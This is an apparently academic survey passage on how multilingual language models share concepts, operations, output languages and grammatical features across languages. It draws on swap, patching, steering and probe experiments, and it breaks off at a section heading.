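In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) mathematically analysed how representation relates to function in networks with two linear layers. If the first layer computes h = Wx and the second computes y = Vh, the output depends only on the product VW. Doubling one of the numbers in h and halving the weights in V that multiply it changes the representation but not the function. Two networks can also have the same h but different outputs because their V differs. Braun and colleagues also found that representations can vary much less without changing the function if the network must still work when noise disturbs its weights, so similar representations may be more informative about function in robust networks.

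### Swapping feature values between languages

A more direct test is to replace a feature's value in one language with its value in another and check whether the model continues as before. Bogdanov and Huang did this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using five small models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi-3. Each model attempted 250 grade-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and wrote out its reasoning. They kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 202 for the larger Qwen model and 60 for Llama. The results therefore describe cases where multilingual reasoning succeeds, and the models may share less on problems they failed in at least one language.

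Bogdanov and Huang trained sparse autoencoders that describe each residual stream vector with 128 features. For each swap, they took a target vector from one language and a donor vector from another, from runs on the same problem and at the same distance from the end of the reasoning. Wherever a feature was active in both, they replaced its target value with its donor value. If f is the target's original list of feature values and f′ the list after the swap, the model continues from

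r′ = r + D(f′ − f),

where r is the target vector and the columns of D are the features' directions. For example, suppose a feature for addition has the value 2 in English and 3 in Chinese, and a feature for English articles is active only in English. The swap adds one unit of the addition feature's direction. It leaves everything else in the vector alone, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

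They then compared the model's next-token probabilities just before the answer, without the swap (p) and with it (q). Their measure of disruption was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

which is 0 if the swap changes nothing. If there are only two possible tokens and the likelier one falls from 80% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.19. If it falls from 80% to 7.5%, the divergence is about 1.6. Dividing by the number of swapped features gives the disruption per feature, which should be low if the features are functionally interchangeable.

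The proportion of active features that two languages shared varied greatly between models. It was 87–96% in Gemma, 1–17% in Phi and 4–6% in Llama. In the Qwen models, it rose with depth, from 11% to 62% in the smaller one and from about 15% to 51% in the larger one.

Gemma's features were widely shared between languages, but this didn't make them more interchangeable. Swapping them changed the most likely next token in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 9–18% in Llama. The average divergence was 1.58 in layers with more than 60% sharing, nearly all of them Gemma's, and 0.20 in layers with less than 15%. Gemma's swaps also replaced many more features, so a larger total divergence is to be expected, but the divergence per replaced feature was about the same in the two groups of layers (0.014 and 0.012).

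A low figure could also mean that the features hardly affect the output. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang shuffled the donor's values among the shared features. In layer 21 of Gemma, the shuffled values were about seven times as disruptive as the unshuffled ones, so the features do affect the output, and a value from one language suits another at least roughly. But a donor from a different maths problem was slightly less disruptive than one from the same problem, so most of what the languages share in that layer seems to concern solving maths problems in general. In layer 29 of the larger Qwen model, a donor from a different problem was 30% more disruptive than one from the same problem, so some of the features there probably represent the particular problem.

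Some of the disruption may come from mismatched reasoning steps rather than from the difference in language. Each model wrote its reasoning separately in each language, so at the same distance from the end, an English run might still be adding two numbers while the Chinese run is already stating the result.

### Higher similarity without better swaps

Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of autoencoders, which they call geometry-invariant. Besides reconstructing vectors, these had to assign similar feature lists to vectors from the same problem, whatever the language or position, and different lists to vectors from different problems. This training changed the dictionary used to describe the language models' activations but left the models themselves unchanged.

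Geometric similarity was not a reliable sign of interchangeability. With the new dictionary, CKA between languages rose in nearly every layer, by as much as 0.67 in Llama. The disruption per feature, which should fall as features become more interchangeable, fell in all 25 Qwen layers, but in only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma. In layer 17 of Llama, it more than tripled.

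Part of this result depends on how the activations were scaled. The autoencoders learned from rescaled activations, but in the main experiment, Bogdanov and Huang applied them to activations at their original scale. When they repeated the swaps with rescaling in six layers, both Qwen results held, but three of the four results from Llama and Phi reversed, including the one from layer 17. The check gave no usable result for Gemma. The new dictionary therefore fairly clearly helped in Qwen, but it is much less clear how often similarity and interchangeability diverge in the other models.

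Similarity still has some value as evidence. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that when Qwen3 models answered multiple-choice questions more similarly in two languages, their sentence vectors for those languages also tended to be more similar. The study did not test whether this correlation was causal. Swapping can also mislead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses image networks that solve the same task using different visual cues, yet one network's later layers could still work with the other's vectors. Likewise, if a model calculated a sum differently in English and Chinese, swapping features of the finished result might not reveal the difference.

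### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If a feature does the same work in two languages, something in training must have caused this. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a possible general reason in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Pictures and sentences are different observations of the same world, so a network that learns to predict either well should come to represent the structure behind both. They also argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ.

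To test this, Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the other pictures with the most similar vectors, did the same for the captions, and measured how many of these neighbours matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

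Some of the earlier evidence for convergence came from unreliable scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that measures such as CKA give positive scores even to unrelated sets of vectors, and that these scores grow with the number of dimensions. Choosing the best-matching pair of layers inflates scores further, especially in deep networks, which have more pairs. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption and recalculating the scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly found that alignment weakened as the test required closer agreement between distances or similarities.

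*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. It argues that the hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about, because without one researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of the same thing.

Experiments with separately trained language models partly answer this objection, since they test whether one model can use another's representation. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small models, each trained on text in a single language. They used about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences to find the rotation that best turned one model's vectors into the other's. On new sentences, this rotation led to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

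They then ran an English model on prompts such as *The capital of France is*, rotated its vectors for the country and put them into a German model that was reading about another country. In 85% of cases, the German model gave a higher probability to the capital of the English model's country. The success rate was 66–85% across five target languages, and 76–98% when the vectors came from the target model itself. Without the rotation, it was below the 50% expected by chance. A case counted as a success if the new capital became more likely, even if it wasn't the most likely answer. Still, the separately trained models had learned similar enough relations among countries for a single rotation to transfer a fact between them.

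### Relabelling the numbers

When two languages share one model, the same later layers process both with no such rotation between them, so a feature is interchangeable only if it already means the same thing in each language. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) suggest that relations in the world can produce this shared meaning by ruling out wrong ways of matching concepts across languages, which they call the relational identifiability hypothesis.

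Arithmetic modulo 5 uses the numbers 0 to 4 and starts again at 0 after 4, like a clock with five hours. Suppose someone knows every addition fact in two languages but has no dictionary for the number words. If they match each number in one language with its double in the other, 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 1, 4 with 3, and 0 with itself. The fact 1 + 3 = 4 then becomes 2 + 1 = 3, which is also true. Every other addition fact stays true as well, so addition alone can't show that this dictionary is wrong. The maximum operation reveals the error, because doubling turns max(1, 3) = 3 into max(2, 1) = 1, which is false.

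Even more wrong dictionaries preserve addition if a number can have one match as an input and another as an answer, which is possible in a network with separate weights for reading and writing numbers. For example, adding 1 to both inputs adds 2 to the answer, so 2 + 3 = 0 becomes 3 + 4 = 2 (modulo 5), and the answer 0 is matched with 2. With subtraction, the two added 1s cancel. Every dictionary that preserves subtraction must match the answer 0 with 0, because any number minus itself is 0, but it can still match the other numbers wrongly.

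Riemenschneider and Frank worked modulo 113, where 12,656 dictionaries preserve addition. Of these, 112 also preserve subtraction, and all 112 match zero with zero. Only the correct dictionary preserves both addition and the maximum.

### The same subspace with different numbers in it

Riemenschneider and Frank trained one-layer transformers on two artificial languages with no tokens in common. Both languages used the same transformer layer, and each model's training data included 30% of the possible input pairs in both languages. They analysed 20 models for each combination of operations, and every model answered at least 98% of the held-out problems correctly in each language.

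In the models trained only on addition, answers in the two languages varied within almost the same eight-dimensional subspace of the 128-dimensional residual stream. The overlap was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. Removing the directions estimated from one language lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points, while removing directions from a separately trained model lowered it by 0.1. By the usual standards of ablation, the subspace was both shared and essential.

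Although the two languages' number representations had the same size and shape, the vectors for the same number pointed in unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.015. Reading one language's final vector with the other language's output vocabulary gave the right number 1.1% of the time, barely above the 0.9% expected by chance. Copying an answer's vector from one language to the other would therefore almost always produce the wrong number.

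With other operations, some or all of the numbers aligned. In the transfer test, Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier to recognise one answer, 0 or 1, using examples from one language, then tested it in the other, where chance accuracy was 50%.

| Operations in training | Cosine, all numbers | Cosine, zero | Transfer, answer 0 | Transfer, answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.015 | 0.051 | 49.4% | 49.2% |
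| Two copies of addition | 0.003 | −0.083 | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Subtraction | −0.008 | 0.907 | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.039 | 0.792 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and maximum | 0.843 | 0.875 | 77.8% | 77.2% |

Subtraction aligned only zero, as the hypothesis predicts, and only the classifier for zero then worked in the second language. Including the maximum aligned the numbers in general, and both classifiers transferred. A second copy of addition had little effect, so extra training alone can't explain the difference. The pattern was much the same when the researchers trained only the classifier and left the transformer unchanged, so the pretrained models already had it.

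They also tested the hypothesis by training new models on addition alone, with each number using the same weights as an input and as an answer within each language. This sharing rules out the dictionaries that move zero. Reading across languages then worked 85.6% of the time for zero and 1.3% of the time for other numbers.

Even if only one dictionary is correct, a model may not use it. The two languages could in principle have separate machinery for computing the maximum, each with its own code for the numbers. The argument seems to require that they share at least part of the machinery, so that both have to supply numbers in a form it can compare. The alignment was also incomplete even with the maximum. The average cosine was 0.843, but reading across languages gave the exact number only 12.5% of the time. Those models were also hard to train. It took 72 attempts to get 20 that met the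 accuracy threshold, though most of the failures missed it narrowly.

The experiment suggests that a model can learn to combine concepts before it aligns them across languages, since the operations determined which numbers the languages aligned. Two languages can also share a subspace without sharing any of the terms in it, and neither subspace overlap nor ablation would reveal this.

### From arithmetic to natural language

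Days of the week repeat in a cycle, like numbers modulo 7. If a model had learned only which day follows which, it could match *lundi* with Tuesday, *mardi* with Wednesday and so on, and every fact about their order would remain true. Learning that offices tend to close on *dimanche* and on Sunday would rule out this matching. Most concepts take part in many such relations, so probably few wrong matchings between two languages would fit everything a model has learned. But relations in natural language are statistical and often vague, and a model may lack evidence for some of them. Riemenschneider and Frank therefore predict weaker alignment for rare concepts and for languages with little training text.

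Ordinary text also has more direct clues, such as shared names, translations and passages that mix languages. The arithmetic experiment shows that a model can align concepts without these clues, but not how much relations contribute when the clues are available. Leino and Tiedemann tested one clue by training four English–Finnish models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on text that was 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% translated sentence pairs. All four reached similar levels of alignment. Added translations therefore aren't necessary, which fits the hypothesis, but the models could also have used the alphabet and the many names and numerals that English and Finnish share.

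An earlier toy experiment, *mOthello* (2024), is harder to interpret. It trained transformers on Othello games written in several artificial languages. Ordinary training did not produce a representation common to all the languages, although sharing tokens between languages helped. Rotating the board by half a turn turns every legal game into another legal game, so at least one wrong matching of squares between languages also fits the rules. This could partly explain why ordinary training did not align all the languages, even though Othello has many relations between moves that might have helped.

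In *mOthello*, a common representation was also not enough for learning to transfer from one language to another. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap in natural language. The study trained 39 billion-parameter models on one or two of five languages and varied how many tokens the vocabulary reserved for each language. With a fairer vocabulary, the vectors of translated sentences matched much better in the early and middle layers. For English and German, at least 90% of sentences were first closest to their own translations at layer 11 instead of layer 13, or at layer 10 with a vocabulary made for just those two languages.

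Transfer hardly changed with the vocabulary. Von Rad and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicted text in one language after also training on another, and every vocabulary came within half a percentage point of the average. This is compatible with the arithmetic results, where transfer required only that a classifier recognise one number in a second language. Predicting text depends on much more than recognising the same content, and the later layers were already well aligned whichever vocabulary was used. Even a large rise in alignment may therefore not improve what a model can do with its second language.

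## Can the concept, the operation and the output language be changed independently?

To complete *The opposite of "small" is "*, a model needs an operation (finding an opposite), something to apply it to (*small*) and a language to answer in. If it stored each combination as a single unit, nobody could change one of these and keep the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tried changing one at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

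### The antonym circuit

They first drew a graph for each English, French and Chinese prompt showing which features influence which. They then pruned the features that had little effect on the answer and grouped the rest by hand.

Early features respond to small size at *small*, *petit* or 小. The tokens of the French word *contraire* together activate abstract features that aren't tied to French. In the middle layers, a group of antonym features activates at the final quotation mark and leads to features that promote words for "large". Meanwhile, other features respond to signs of the language, such as a French opening quotation mark or the beginning of a Chinese document. These language features activate features for the answer in that language, such as "big" in Chinese.

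The three circuits were similar, but only 10 of the 20 multilingual features active on all three prompts appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning may explain part of this gap, since a feature just above the cut-off in one language could fall just below it in another.

The graphs also don't show how the antonym features affect attention. These features seem to produce "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and so what information the heads bring to the final position. Lindsey and colleagues' stand-in network reuses the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information reached the final position but not why the heads brought it there.

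### Three swaps

To change the operation, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of synonym features that were active on the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. In each antonym run, they pushed the antonym features below zero and activated the synonym features. The model answered with a synonym of *small* in the language of the prompt, even in French and Chinese. The features for "large" became weaker, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same.

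This swap required unnaturally high activity in the synonym features. The answer changed only when they reached about four times their activity in the English prompt, and the researchers set them to six times. One possible reason is that the features capture only part of the model's activity, so the rest may still have indicated an antonym. But the threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if the features have the same function in each.

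For the second swap, they replaced the size features at *small*, *petit* or 小 with heat features from an English prompt about *hot*. The model then gave the opposite of *hot* in the language of the original prompt. For the third, they replaced the language-detecting features in the first few layers with those for another language. The model then answered with a word for "large" in the new language.

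Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups of features before they measured the effects of changing them, so the results are harder to explain as lucky selection. But they say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The swaps therefore show that a model can keep the concept, the operation and the output language separate, but they don't measure how often it does.

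### Twelve combinations

Two operations, two operands and three languages make twelve combinations.

| Operation and operand | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym of *small* | original prompt | original prompt | original prompt |
| Synonym of *small* | operation swap | operation swap | operation swap |
| Antonym of *hot* | operand swap | operand swap | operand swap |
| Synonym of *hot* | not reported | not reported | not reported |

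The operation and operand swaps reached six new cells. The four in French and Chinese are the most informative, because the new features came from English prompts. The language swap only moved the model from one cell in the top row to another. Reaching the bottom row would require changing the operation and operand together, and Lindsey and colleagues report no experiment that changes two factors at once.

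A model could fill in the bottom row correctly without applying an operation to anything. Suppose it adds up points for each candidate word and picks the word with the most. *Small* gives a point each to *large* and *little*, and *hot* gives one each to *cold* and *warm*. The antonym features give a point each to *large* and *cold*, and the synonym features give one each to *little* and *warm*. The right word then gets two points in all four cases, and no other word gets more than one. But the antonym features have the same effect whatever the operand is, and the model only adds their points to the operand's.

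Such a model fails if *large* takes the place of *hot*. Let a, y, s and l be the amounts by which the antonym features, the synonym features, *small* and *large* favour words for bigness over words for smallness. Correct answers require

a + s > 0 (antonym of *small*)

y + s < 0 (synonym of *small*)

a + l < 0 (antonym of *large*)

y + l > 0 (synonym of *large*).

Adding the first and last lines gives a + y + s + l > 0, but adding the middle two gives a + y + s + l < 0. No numbers satisfy all four conditions, so the effect of the antonym features must depend on the operand.

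Attention could create this dependence because a head multiplies what it reads at *small* by a weight that depends on the features at the final position. The step missing from the graphs may therefore be the one in which the operation acts on the operand. Claude 3.5 Haiku can presumably find the opposites of both *small* and *large*, so it must have a step like this, but the swaps don't show that the step is the same in every language.

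### Moving a concept without its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to separate concepts from languages in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by a word to translate. For example, the task was to translate *book* from German into Italian in a source prompt, and *lemon* from French into Chinese in a target prompt. They copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the target run, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 prompt pairs.

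Patching any layer up to 11 left the answer as the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching a layer from 12 to 16 changed it to *limone*, the Italian word for "lemon", and patching a later layer changed it to *libro*, the Italian word for "book". So at the last token, the model determines the output language before the concept. The order seems to depend on the task, since Constanza Fierro and others found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

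This experiment never produced the fourth combination, "book" in Chinese. By the time the source vector contains the concept, it also contains the instruction to write Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, replacing the vectors there from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", so the patch had changed the concept and kept the output language.

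Two explanations remained. The model might represent the concept separately from its language, or it might represent "book in German" as one unit and have a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To decide between them, the researchers averaged the vectors for a concept over several source languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part z and a language part uᵢ, the average keeps all of z and mixes only the language parts, as in the mixtures that Schut and colleagues made. If concept and language were inseparable, no translation procedure should be able to use the average.

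They averaged five source prompts with different input and output languages. The average worked better than a single source, both in this model and in several others, including Llama 2 70B. Averaging over different prompts for a single pair of languages brought no improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The models could also write definitions of the averaged concepts, and these were about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones the models wrote when prompted with the word itself.

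The main test is slightly weakened because Chinese was among the five input languages, so one source prompt already contained the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce. The concepts were also simple, and the researchers wonder how a model would represent *Waldeinsamkeit*, a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Why averaging helps

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 398 concepts at 26 stages of EuroLLM-1.7B's training. They averaged over up to 42 source language pairs, excluding both languages of the target prompt. They also required the model to produce the whole word, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured only the probability of its first token.

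For most target language pairs, the model produced the right word at least as often from the averaged concept as when it translated the word directly. This was already true early in training. The gains were largest for English output, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, so a concept vector may be easier to express in some languages than in others even if it is independent of its source language.

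When native speakers examined the outputs, some of the gains turned out to have little to do with better translation. The French *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Translating it directly, the model chose "avocado", but with the averaged vector it chose "attorney", which the test counted as correct. The other source languages don't share the ambiguity, so averaging removes the unwanted meaning. Similarly, the model copied the French *tour* into English when translating directly, but wrote "tower" with the averaged vector.

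These cases suggest that a word's vector also contains a part, eᵢ, specific to that concept in that language. Each vector is then z + uᵢ + eᵢ, and averaging shrinks the eᵢ terms too if they differ from one language to the next. The improvement therefore shows that the part common to all the languages is enough for translation, but it doesn't show that a French vector contains only a concept and a marker for French. For the rarest French and Spanish words, averaging produced more wrong English translations than direct translation did.

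### Carrying an operation between languages

The antonym features act much like a function vector, which represents a task instead of a concept. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024. To make one for translation, researchers run a model on prompts with a few correct example translations, then on the same prompts with those translations shuffled. In the shuffled runs, they replace each attention head's output with its average output from the unshuffled runs and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples.

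In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built function vectors from English words paired with their Spanish, German or French translations. In three small models, the vector from each language pair raised the rank of correct translations among possible next tokens in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The words that gained the most probability often included translations into several languages. The vectors therefore seem to represent translation in general, without specifying the target language.

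Depending on the model, 6 to 8 of the 10 most effective heads were the same for every language pair. Removing the vector's direction made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on unrelated tests by at most 1 to 2 percentage points. However, a higher rank is a modest success, because a word that rises from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from being the answer, as Laiyk and colleagues point out.

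In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) achieved full translations by supplying the language as a second vector. They looked for one group of attention heads that handles meaning and another that handles the target language, using two kinds of corrupted examples. Examples translated into a mixture of languages kept the meaning but gave no clue to the target language, while random sentences in the right language showed the target language but lost the meaning. The top 5% of heads for each purpose had only about 23% of their members in common (overlap divided by union was 0.13).

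The researchers then gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence with no instruction to translate it. Adding vectors from about 1% of the heads in each group produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction. Either vector alone gave poor results. They also took the two vectors from different language pairs, for example the vector for preserving meaning from English–Hindi and the vector for the output language from English–French. The quality stayed about the same, except when the pairs involved Wolof, which the model handles badly.

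This experiment sets two factors at once, from separate sources, while the prompt supplies the third. But preserving a sentence's meaning is an unusually simple operation because the output should have the same content as the input, whereas finding an antonym requires the model to change the content.

With the language heads switched off, the model could no longer keep to a non-English target language and mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote in English, though its translations were less accurate. This fits the view that English is the default output language.

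In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested labelling the emotions in a sentence, an operation that does more than preserve meaning. They made one function vector each from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian examples, and tried each vector on all five languages. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B scored 18.4 out of 100 on Chinese sentences. The Chinese vector raised this to 43.5 and the English one to 44.2. For every language tested, the scores with the five vectors were within 4 points of each other.

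Xue and colleagues also added irrelevant labels, such as colours and nations, to the list of possible answers. The model's scores fell to between 0 and 8, and function vectors recovered most of the loss. The model probably used the vectors to identify the task and its existing ability to recognise emotions in each language to carry it out. This is still a form of recombination, since an operation taken from English examples worked on Chinese content.

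### Language as a direction

If the output language is a separate factor, moving activations in a single direction should change it. Srivastav ablated such a direction in Qwen 3.5-2B and also added it at different strengths. Switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24 and met strong resistance at layer 12, but switching from Chinese to English met no such resistance. The effective layers were 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 for English to Spanish, and 12 to 17 for Spanish to English. No single layer therefore controls the output language for all pairs. Steering in the last layer changed the language easily, but the text tended to collapse into repetition.

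It is less clear whether steering the output language preserves the content. Srivastav reports that it does, but measured only the language, repetition and variety of the output. In one published example, the model reads a sentence about a diabetes researcher and normally begins to discuss it. When steered towards Spanish, it instead asks what the user's question is about. But in another example, where Llama 3.2 1B refused a harmful request in Spanish, steering changed the language to English and preserved the refusal.

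*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) scored language and content separately, using short stories that each have a right and a wrong ending. A steered text passes only if a classifier recognises the target language, the text is closer in meaning to the right ending than to the wrong one, and its word sequences are not unusually improbable for that language. The meaning test is lenient, since irrelevant text would pass it about half the time. Even so, success varied considerably between models and language pairs.

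A large push towards a language can damage the content by moving a vector to a place that later layers handle badly. The usual method adds the difference between the average activations for two languages, whatever the current activation is. Michaelov and colleagues instead train a probe for the target language and make the smallest change that satisfies it. If w is the probe's direction, x the activation and c the score required, they add

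((c − w · x) / |w|²) w

when the score is too low, and nothing otherwise. With w = (3, 4), x = (1, 0) and c = 8, the score starts at 3 and the change is (0.6, 0.8). This method did at least as well as the usual one in most of the eight models and needed less tuning. But an earlier benchmark, which *LangFIR* (2026) cites, found that the simple difference of averages consistently beat more complex methods.

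Steering can improve accuracy even without a language signal. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added language vectors to help models with tasks in twelve languages. Using each language's own vector raised average accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, to 65.87%. Random vectors of the same length, chosen by the same validation procedure, raised it by 1.4 points.

Qian and Scherrer took the opposite approach and removed content from a vector that switches the output to English. Using a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 4B, they subtracted the features that were active for a particular text but not for most others, then patched the vector in. At layer 16, the reduced vector still switched the language, and translations scored 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. The same subtraction lowered the score by 3.6 points at layer 17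 and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Subtracting an equal amount of randomly chosen features produced worse translations than this at every layer tested. The language signal can therefore work without the text's content, but layer 16 was the only layer where the researchers could remove that content without making the translations worse.

### When the languages are related

Languages aren't equally independent of each other. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied the 28 possible pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words, such as an English word and its French equivalent. They then measured the overlap between two such directions g and h as

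gᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors for the whole vocabulary. This corrects for properties that tend to vary together in that vocabulary. For example, suppose that two properties each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) have an ordinary product of 0.5, but their corrected overlap is 0.

Most pairs without a language in common had an overlap near zero. That alone means little, because directions in a space with many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. The four Germanic languages formed a rough tetrahedron, with closer relatives nearer to each other, and the directions within the tetrahedron were almost perpendicular to a direction for Germanic languages in general. So the models may represent a language partly by its family and partly by what distinguishes it within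 that family. Some of the overlap reflects spelling conventions, such as the capital letters on German nouns.

Adding these directions to a model's activations made words in the expected language more likely, but gave only limited control over the text the model wrote. Marinov and colleagues therefore treat the interventions as a diagnostic, not a way to control the output.

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, vectors from related languages could partly substitute for each other. Accuracy on Galician tasks was 73.81% with the Galician vector and 71.43% with the Catalan one. On average, accuracy was 63.59% with a vector from the nearest language and 62.10% with one from the most distant language, which was slightly lower than with random vectors.

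The same closeness makes it hard to switch the output between related languages. Patching the end of the prompt changed at most 8% of Qian and Scherrer's outputs from Ukrainian to Russian. Yet sparse features accounted for over 90% of the direction that separates these two languages, so the difference is clearly in the vector. It may have little effect at that position because other tokens in the prompt, including the example translations, also indicate the language. A safety team that steers a model in one language could therefore affect a related language by accident and still be unable to control which of the two the model uses.

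### Recombination without order

A model that represents operations, operands and output languages independently can reuse them instead of storing every combination separately. With 100 operations, 1,000 operands and 50 languages, it would need 1,150 parts to cover five million combinations. The experiments on antonyms, translation and emotions suggest that models have at least some reusable parts of this kind.

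But in each of these experiments, the parts belong to different categories, so they fit together in only one sensible way. Given an antonym operation, *small* and French, the task can only be to produce the opposite of *small* in French. An unordered collection of features is therefore enough to specify the task. Such a collection can't distinguish *John loves Mary* from *Mary loves John*, so independent control of attributes doesn't establish the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

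Compositionality also requires nesting, in which one operation acts on the result of another. The mother of John's father and the father of John's mother are different people, but adding the function vectors for *mother of* and *father of* in the same layer gives the same sum in either order, so the sum can't distinguish them. A model could avoid this problem by applying one operation in an earlier layer and the other in a later one. To show that a model does this, researchers would have to change the result of the first operation and check that the second then acts on the new person.

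## Are grammatical mechanisms shared across languages?

In *The men near the cabinet are*, the verb is plural because *men* is plural, even though *cabinet* is closer. The same rule applies to any subject and verb, and Spanish, Russian and Farsi have similar rules. A model could share all its concepts between languages and still have separate mechanisms for each language's grammar.

### Early evidence from probes

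Much of the early work on this question used Multilingual BERT, Google's model trained on 104 languages. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) applied structural probes, which use distances between word vectors to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. Across eleven languages, a probe trained on the test language correctly recovered an average of 76.8% of the links between words, and one trained only on the other ten recovered 70.4%. With randomised attention layers, the figure was 52.9%.

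Similar word order doesn't seem to explain this. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, and probes trained on languages that nearly always use one order did about equally well on both kinds of French adjective. Chi and colleagues also subtracted the vectors of linked words, such as a verb and its subject. The differences formed clusters that largely matched linguists' categories, with English and French examples grouped together. The probes had learned only distances, not the names of the relations.

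*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou et al., 2021) trained classifiers to distinguish the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects in 24 languages. The classifiers were right 82.61% of the time on average when applied to languages they hadn't trained on. But what counts as a subject varies between languages. English treats *the lawyer* in *The lawyer laughed* like the subject of *The lawyer chased the dog*, whereas Basque gives it the same case as the object. None of the classifiers had trained on sentences like *The lawyer laughed*, but those trained on Basque, or on Hindi and Urdu, which partly follow the Basque pattern, were more likely to label the nouns in such sentences as objects, including in other languages. So the languages seem to have similar but not identical representations of subjects.

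The classifiers' decisions also varied with whether a noun referred to something living, so they may have partly detected whether it was the kind of thing that usually performs actions. Like all probes, they couldn't show that the model used the information they detected.

### Features for number, gender and tense

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for individual features in Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, which Cohere built for 23 languages. They trained a probe for each grammatical property in each language, such as number in German, and a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. They then estimated how strongly each autoencoder feature influenced each probe and kept the top 32.

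For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The two models had similar amounts of overlap, which suggests that a model can learn shared grammatical features without training on a balanced mixture of languages.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature on the lists of at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. A small group of features therefore accounts for most of the probes' success in many languages. But this experiment measured effects on the probes, and the researchers noticed that features with a large effect on a probe didn't always have a similar effect on the model's own output.

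The researchers tested how shared features affect the model's output by editing them during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each grammatical property, they chose one shared feature and held it at a multiple of its highest normal value while the model wrote. This was often enough to turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and it seldom changed the other properties. But for some properties, one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to adjust the strength of the edit for each property and language, and some edits produced nonsense.

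Features for different grammatical properties partly overlap. On average, two properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%. The larger overlap may be because words such as the French *il* ("he") express both. A model may therefore have reusable parts for number and gender and also store some frequent combinations of the two.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* selected neurons and features that were active mainly for one language. Writing Hindi in the Latin alphabet activated an almost entirely different set of these units, while many of the same units stayed active when the words of a sentence were shuffled. So the units that identify a language may depend mostly on how its text looks, while other units in the same model represent grammar across languages. This would make the results compatible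 with the findings above.

### Where English and Chinese use different circuits

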